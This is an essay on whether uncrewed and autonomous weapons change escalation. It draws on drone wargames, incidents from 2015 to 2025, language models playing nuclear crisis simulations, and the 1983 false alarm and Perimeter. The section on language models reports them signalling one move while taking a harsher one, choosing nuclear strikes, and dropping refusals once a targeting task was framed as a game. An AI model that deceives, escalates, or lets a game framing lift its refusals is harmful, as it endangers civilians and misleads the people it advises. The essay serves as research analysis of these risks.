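*Wargame of Drones* (2022) describes seven wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg designed to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 players with military experience to teams, which acted as American military planners advising a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had a territorial dispute with a US ally and had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board were dead. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

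All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, random assignment would put all three teams that recommended strikes in the crewed group only one time in 35.

The teams that had lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, partly because they feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. But they also joked about the loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. In one of the other games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg thinks that anger played some part, but that the teams mostly argued about costs, reputation and how to prevent another attack.

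The crewed MC-12 also costs more than the uncrewed Predator, about $17 million compared with about $4 million, and its crew had died. Lin-Greenberg partly addressed these differences with a survey of 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when its pilot had survived, so American deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

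All the players in the games responded to a script, so two sides could not trade escalating attacks. The players were also military planners, whereas a president might care more about public opinion. Every drone in the study had a remote pilot.

### Whether crewless weapons lower the threshold for force

Drones could calm a crisis in this way but also make crises more common, through the moral hazard described earlier. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, shares Guterres's concern that armed drones may make force easier to use. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

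That is good evidence about which aircraft Americans prefer to send, but weaker evidence that drones cause additional conflicts, because some drone flights replace crewed ones that would have happened anyway. Lin-Greenberg also cites studies suggesting that the public cares more about whether an operation will succeed than about casualties. Drones are cheaper than cruise missiles and can watch a target for hours before anyone decides to strike, but cruise missiles have let governments attack without risking pilots for decades.

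A country also has less reason to hold fire if it expects no retaliation for shooting down a drone, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in another wargame. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his argument that drones produce more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

Retaliation could become more or less common, depending on the size of each effect. In the invented example below, drones fly three times as many missions as crewed aircraft, and each drone mission is three times as likely to end in a shootdown.

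| | Crewed aircraft | Drones, strong restraint | Drones, weaker restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of a shootdown on each mission | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Expected shootdowns | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of retaliation for each shootdown | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected retaliations | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

With nine times as many shootdowns, drones reduce the number of retaliations only if the chance of retaliation for each shootdown is below about 6.7%, a ninth of 60%. Lin-Greenberg's four restrained teams are too few to show that the chance is that low. Even if planners retaliated for half of all drone losses, all four teams would hold back about 6% of the time. Retaliation for a drone may also be milder, a difference not included in this count.

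### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

Two incidents in 2015 come close to a natural version of Lin-Greenberg's experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though not on Turkey itself. The jet was also Russia's second loss, and Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses can provoke a stronger response.

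On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Donald Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due. A general had told him that about 150 people would die, and he considered this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

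The World (2022) attributes the US restraint to the Global Hawk being a drone. Trump partly supported this when he said that there was "nobody in the drone" and that a pilot would have made a big difference. But this explanation seems too simple. The US government came close to bombing Iran over the loss of the drone, and Trump said he stopped because of the number of Iranians expected to die. He might have gone ahead if the planned strike had threatened only an empty radar station.

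An Iranian commander later said that his forces could also have shot down a nearby US patrol aircraft with 35 people on board, but chose not to. If this is true, Iran picked the drone because it expected a milder response. The lack of a crew would then have made the shootdown more likely and the retaliation weaker, as Lin-Greenberg's argument predicts.

The case shows very little about autonomy. The Global Hawk could follow a planned route largely by itself, but operators on the ground supervised it and it carried no weapons. People also decided to fire the Iranian missile and to cancel the American strikes.

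### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is less reassuring. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both countries then used many drones. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harops. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night, and that from early analysis of the wreckage they appeared to be Turkish-made Songars. By 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

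The Songar is a small, remotely piloted armed drone. The Harop is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into its target. An operator can choose the target by video, or the Harop can find a radar by its signals and attack it without further instructions. In the radar-hunting mode it is an autonomous weapon. Neither country has published enough to show how often, if ever, India used it in that mode.

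The 2026 Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* calls this probably the first conflict between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used "AI-augmented weapons". That term is broad enough to include a remotely piloted drone with a little software to help it aim. The article also describes how misinformation on social media made it hard to tell what was happening and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. Such misinformation would have been a problem even if humans had piloted every weapon.

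Drones may have given the two governments a way to keep responding without risking more pilots. They may also have spread the fighting to places that neither side would have attacked with crewed aircraft. The fighting escalated from the first strikes to attacks on air bases in only three days, but India had begun with missiles and crewed aircraft, and nobody can say what would have happened without the drones.

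The conflict exposes a limit of Lin-Greenberg's findings, which concern the loss of a drone and not an attack by one. A government may react mildly to losing an uncrewed aircraft, but when a drone attack kills its citizens, it has much the same reasons to retaliate as if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

### Experiments on autonomy itself

Stanford's Hoover Institution has run a series of wargames about an AI-enabled weapon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams, mainly to compare them with language models. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and recommended rules for using the weapon. The researchers randomly told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or only a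 little.

Neither fact had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended. Perhaps the players were equally cautious about any AI weapon, or paid little attention to the details. With about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 30% of teams choosing an option in one group and 70% in the other.

In the next part of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The organisers also varied China's reaction, which did affect the teams' next steps. But every team faced a misfire by the same kind of weapon, and none faced a mistake by a human gunner, so the game cannot show whether people respond differently when a machine makes the error.

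The Vox journalist played a version of this game in autumn 2025 as one of China's military leaders. Every group required a human order before the AI system could fire, and kept that rule as the crisis grew worse. The system still malfunctioned and killed Americans, as scripted. The players' caution is encouraging, but they were policy experts in a conference room in Washington. They did not face the jamming that has led Ukraine's drone makers to move towards more autonomy.

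*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible or effective. British members of parliament and two samples of the British public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to take certain military steps to help. Some participants read a vague threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that would be carried out either by people or by an automated system. Participants found the explicit threats more credible than the vague one. All three samples provided some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

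This gives some support to the RAND players' idea that handing control to a machine can show resolve, and it suggests a dangerous incentive to automate. But the researchers told participants that the system was automatic, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe Moscow. Automation could also backfire, because the automated threat made members of the public more supportive of military spending than the vague threat did. The public also thought the automated threat was more likely than a human-controlled one to end in accidental nuclear use, although members of parliament did not.

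Other recent studies measure approval of autonomous weapons, which is very different from deciding to attack with them in a crisis. *AI on the Battlefield?*, which surveyed 2,500 Americans, found more support for these weapons among people who favoured AI in general, held militarist views or saw other countries as competitors. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 study from the Peace Research Center Prague, notes that earlier experiments mostly asked Americans and often involved terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

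Researchers have tested the effect of having no crew fairly directly, and they have tested automation in nuclear threats, but there appears to be no published experiment on whether autonomy changes how leaders retaliate. Such an experiment could compare responses to remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) included both types in tabletop battles, but it studied how well the vehicles fought.

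A suitable experiment would have an enemy drone kill the same number of people in every game. Half the teams would be told that a remote pilot had fired, and half that the drone had chosen the target itself. The second group might hold back because the attack could have been a malfunction, or they might be angrier that the enemy had let a machine decide. If the true retaliation rates were 40% in one group and 60% in the other, researchers would need about 97 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four players per team, that is nearly 800 people, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28.

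## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024, several researchers have had language models act as national leaders or their advisers in crisis games. Recruiting nearly 800 experienced people to play would be slow and expensive, while models can play thousands of games at much lower cost. The results are weak evidence of how people would behave. They matter mainly because armed forces have started to use such models for analysis and advice.

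### The first experiments, in 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put one model at a time in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and in rare cases they chose nuclear strikes. Rivera (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, points out that the most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

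Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same US–China crisis they had given their 214 human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the human teams on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not more like people. The researchers also asked the models to simulate teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference between them. All these models are now several generations old.

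### How Payne's tournament worked

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the most detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, split every turn into three phases to learn why the models acted as well as what they did. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it announced what it intended to do (the signal), then chose what it would really do (the action). Both sides acted at the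 same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the starting position, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne gave each step a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but showed the models only the descriptions.

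Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The program disclosed the accident only to the side whose action it had changed.

After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities stood at 850 on the ladder but counted as only 350 until either side had used a nuclear weapon. If the opponent chose all-out conventional war, which stood at 100, the gap was 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 after it, so the same threat gained about three times as much territory. The rule was meant to reflect the idea that threats need proof of willingness, but it also gave both sides a reason to use a nuclear weapon early.

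### Rates of nuclear use

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Every model has 14 games, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher (125+) | Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | Full-scale nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
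| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games and 850 in 76%. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the first figure as games with "tactical nuclear use". That description is slightly too strong, because the steps at 850 and 950 are threats, and a model that made one counted as having passed 450 even if it had not used a nuclear weapon. Payne reports three cases of such threats before any nuclear use. Even if all three came from separate games in which neither side used nuclear weapons, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have included a nuclear strike.

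Press reports caused more confusion. The headline of Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) sounds as if it describes individual decisions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose a step at 450 or above in at most 11% of its moves. The two figures are compatible because an average game had about 16 turns, and therefore about 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move independently had a 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games would include at least one that did.

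No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and "somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give in. A simpler explanation is that the scoring may have discouraged concessions. A side that made one would usually lose territory at once, and the models could see the territory change after every turn. Nuclear exchanges destroyed forces on both sides, but civilian deaths did not affect who won.

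The signals were often misleading. At low levels, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at higher levels its actions went beyond them in 60–70% of cases. Payne told Axios that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The game required a separate signal and action and allowed them to differ, so the models did not have to invent deception themselves.

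### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two formats, losing all four of its open-ended games against other models but winning six of eight with a deadline. Its median highest step per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Claude won six of six open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it had interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness.

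In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The strike made sense in the game because play ended there, but a real leader would face retaliation, fallout and the reactions of other governments.

As Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from the stories that came with them. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, each was warned that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Running the same story with and without a deadline would be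 a cleaner test.

### The three full-scale wars

Models reached full-scale nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario where an enemy strike was imminent. The prompt had set the chance that the other side was about to attack, *p* in the earlier table on crisis stability, close to one.

The accident rule caused the other two. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and the program raised both to 1000. GPT-5.2 never chose full-scale war itself. The LessWrong essay objects that Payne's accidents could only make an action more severe, although a real failure can also stop a missile from launching. It also objects that the published rates mix accidents with choices. This mixing could affect the rates for lower thresholds too. If no model reached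 450 in more than 11% of its moves, the tournament had at most about 70 such moves, compared with 46 accidents.

When accidents occurred, none of the models told its opponent that the move had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider it, and opponents treated the accidents as evidence of aggression. In the earlier example of the shelled watchtower, a quick call and a credible apology could have helped. In the simulations, an apology might not have worked, since the opponent had no means of checking it.

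### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios and asked models to recommend one option from a fixed list. About half the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping others from acquiring them. The team varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models (versions of Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Llama and Qwen) answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

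In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of responses, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random. Nearly all of these nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude never did.

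The answers were also inconsistent. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over all models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues rightly say that they cannot determine from their design whether such differences are appropriate.

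The wording mattered less. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

A fixed list of options can force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. To check this, the researchers repeated a small sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses on the other subjects. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element. Many combined options already on the list, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two reviewers matched the alternative to the answer the model had usually given before. The list therefore seems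 to have distorted the escalation results only to a limited extent. It distorted the arms control results more. In 14 of 24 responses on that subject, models rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing and proposed conditional cooperation instead.

### Why the results differ so much

In a third experiment, described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. All three experiments included GPT-5.2.

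| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Make one move, with victory guaranteed by a launch | A nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
| Payne | Lead a state for up to 40 turns against another model | A step at 450 or above in 64% of games, including accidents |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a short scenario | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

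The studies measured different things, so their numbers can't be meaningfully averaged, and none is the model's true rate. Touchent measured whether a model would refrain from a move that carried no penalty under the rules. Jensen and colleagues measured single recommendations in situations with no score to win. Payne measured whether a long contest ever crossed a given threshold, which depends partly on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

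Low rates for single decisions can also add up. If a leader has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, a game with 31 independent choices has a 47% chance of including at least one nuclear use. Real choices are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely and a calm turn may lead to more calm. A benchmark of single questions cannot measure these effects.

In Touchent's main finding, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a separate test with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about the atomic bombings may explain this, which is plausible but untested. Most models launched nearly every time in any language.

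### Fictional stakes and missing human players

The models were playing games, and may choose differently when the consequences are real. Common Dreams quotes Tong Zhao, a scholar of nuclear policy, as saying that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. To reduce this problem, Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and the models still escalated. But Touchent used a board game because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching. This suggests that games overstate how readily some models would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. It also means that a user can get around a refusal by calling the problem a game, and military planners regularly use games.

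The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. Nobody knows how people would have played under Payne's rules. He calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises were not scored on territory. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers, because experts disagree so much that a fair baseline would need a large and varied group. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, but their game had no nuclear options. They cite older research in which the US military replaced human wargame players with computer models and saw more nuclear use. That is some reason to expect language models to use nuclear weapons in a game more readily than people would, but it does not show how much more readily.

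In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Their answer, given in the title, is "We Don't Know". Possible sources of escalation include training data, later training on human ratings, the prompt and the rules of the game. Experiments so far have usually changed only one or two of these.

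### Reducing escalation through prompts and settings

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed that simple changes can greatly affect how much a model escalates. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain.

Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. Adding a prompt that asked the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%, while one that asked it to think about ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%. Ten runs of the game included about six nuclear actions in total without any changes, and none with the de-escalation prompt.

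Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed. But they tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so the model may just have become more passive. If a 50-word instruction can make a model milder, another could make it harsher, and an officer under pressure to find a way to win might well write one that does.

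### Tests of late-2026 models

The models in Payne's tournament and the benchmark are out of date. No similarly large study of nuclear crises appears to have used the leading models of late 2026, but there are two smaller tests of how such models behave in war.

In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), testers asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to look for people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians, and those that refused complied once the testers presented the task as a game. Touchent found the same weakness in older models. The test covered targeting, not decisions about whether to start or widen a war.

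*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal experiment published on a personal website. In one dilemma, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country, and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The gap between 0 and 27 is far too large to be chance. Because only the victims' nationality changed, the gap has no obvious justification in military doctrine, unlike the differences between countries in the benchmark. But the result comes from a single dilemma that did not involve nuclear weapons, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern.

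### Military use and the step from leader to adviser

Publicly known military uses of language models mostly involve analysis, planning and advice. The Pentagon was testing five models for planning in July 2023. Two years later, Elbaum and Panter wrote that US national security agencies had begun using commercial models and that developers were building tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced its own AI platform, GenAI.mil. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that described Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and they expect these companies' models to become part of existing military tools.

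There is no public evidence that a government has let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep that decision. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. It is much less clear which questions officers ask the models, or how often they follow the answers.

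In Payne's tournament, a model's choice took effect immediately. When a model only advises, a person can reject its recommendation, ask again or consult somebody else, which should filter out many bad ideas. However, Rivera and colleagues warn that over-reliance on the advice, a form of automation bias, could leave the model making the decisions in practice.

Inconsistency creates a different problem for advisers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and five officers independently ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will receive that recommendation. A leader who hears only the most striking answers will have a distorted picture of what the model usually recommends. Running the question many times and reporting all the answers would help, but that takes discipline in a crisis.

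A model can also do harm without recommending anything. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about AI that floods leaders with information, speeds up a crisis and amplifies their psychological blind spots. The chatbot error that reportedly almost led the US military to intercept a Chinese vessel was closer to this kind of failure than to anything in Payne's games. A benchmark that tests only which action a model recommends would not have revealed the danger, because a model that recommends cautious actions can still misidentify a ship's cargo.

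## Nuclear early warning, automatic retaliation and the demand for human control

Computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack long before language models existed. In the best-known case, in 1983, a Soviet officer decided the computer was wrong, and people have cited his decision ever since as a reason to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. About the same time, Soviet engineers were building a system to retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead. These cases are the closest thing to a historical test of the claim that AI in nuclear command raises the risk of nuclear war, although neither involved modern AI.

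### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), looked for the heat of rocket engines above American missile fields. They viewed the fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable, but no missiles had been launched. The usual explanation is that sunlight had bounced off high clouds into a satellite's sensor, in a rare alignment the designers had not allowed for.

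In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov at his console in the Serpukhov-15 command centre outside Moscow. His job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, and he had no power to launch anything. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Operators who checked the satellite's images saw no missiles, and ground radars had found none either, although a missile would have been below their horizon for the first part of its half-hour flight. He admitted that he had been far from certain.

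Accounts differ on how close this came to war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. The false alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. But Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to launch on the evidence of a single system.

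This is a reasonable point, although a government has an obvious interest in making it. Petrov was probably one of several safeguards. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the radars would still have detected nothing. The danger was that Soviet leaders might not have waited for the radars, or that the United States might have seen Soviet forces go on alert and responded.

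*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes other false alarms. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced similar warnings. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. People can cause false alarms too. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached its radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

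People caught the error in all four cases, which supports keeping human checks, but four is a small sample. If people caught only half of such errors, they would still catch four in a row about 6% of the time. The record is also biased toward errors that people caught, because a false alarm that led to all-out nuclear war would have left few people to document it.

### How far to trust an alarm

Some invented numbers help explain Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. Over 10 million days, the detector would catch about 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 9% of the time (99 in 1,099), even though the detector is almost always right.

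Other evidence can change this figure a great deal.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm on an ordinary day | 9% |
| A second, independent detector also raises an alarm | 99.9% |
| The second detector finds nothing | 0.1% |
| One detector raises an alarm in a crisis, when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| The same alarm in a crisis, but it shows only five missiles | 17% |

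The last row uses Petrov's argument about the number of missiles. It assumes that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few, while half of all false alarms would show a similar number. A machine could make the same calculation only if its designers had thought to include it.

The crisis row shows that false alarms are most dangerous when relations are already bad, because leaders then have good reason to take an alarm more seriously even though the detector is no more accurate.

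AI might reduce false alarms by combining more data. If false alarms occurred on only one day in a million, an alarm on an ordinary day would have about a 91% chance of being real. But showing that a detector was this good would be almost impossible, because testers would need about 3 million days, or more than 8,000 years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident. Testing whether the detector catches real attacks is even harder, because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, so it would learn the developers' assumptions about how such a war would start.

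### Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", was a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous and say that it may still be active in some form. Horowitz cautions that experts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most accounts describe roughly these steps:

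1. In a crisis, people switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders.
4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters flew over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

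The second and third steps were automatic, as was the transfer of authority. People still decided whether to switch the system on and, in most versions, whether to launch. This makes Perimeter less extreme than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody can stop once it is running. But the officers in the bunker would have known only that the sensors had detected explosions and that nobody was answering, whereas Petrov could compare the alarm with other evidence and telephone his headquarters.

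Perimeter arguably made nuclear war less likely. A leader who receives a warning like the one in 1983 has perhaps ten minutes to decide. If he waits and the attack is real, the first warheads may kill him before he can order retaliation, so he has a reason to launch on a warning that may be false. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether anything exploded, knowing that his forces would retaliate even if he died. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later defended it on these grounds.

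The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter fits this explanation. A system cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders. Secrecy also had a drawback, because American planners who thought killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation did not know they were wrong.

The system might also have mistaken an accident for an attack. One event could have satisfied both of its automatic checks, for explosions and for lost communications, even though the two seem independent. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, for example, could have triggered the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. This would have mattered only if somebody had already switched the system on, but they would have done so in a crisis, when the officers in the bunker were most likely to believe that an attack had happened.

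In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American automatic retaliation system in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Supporters of automation argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, leave leaders less time to respond. This is a real problem, but the United States could also address it by protecting its communications better or giving more people authority to act if the president dies. Both measures would reduce the pressure to launch early without relying on sensors to detect the start of a nuclear war.

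### Whether automated threats are more believable

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government could also use automation to threaten others. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that he can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing control of a nuclear launch to a computer could have the same effect. The computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal.

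Their experiments on a Russian invasion of Estonia, described earlier, tested this idea. The table compares answers to a version in which Vladimir Putin would give the launch order himself with answers to one in which a computer would. Each member of the public read one version, and members of parliament (MPs) read both.

| Participants | Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat |
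|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
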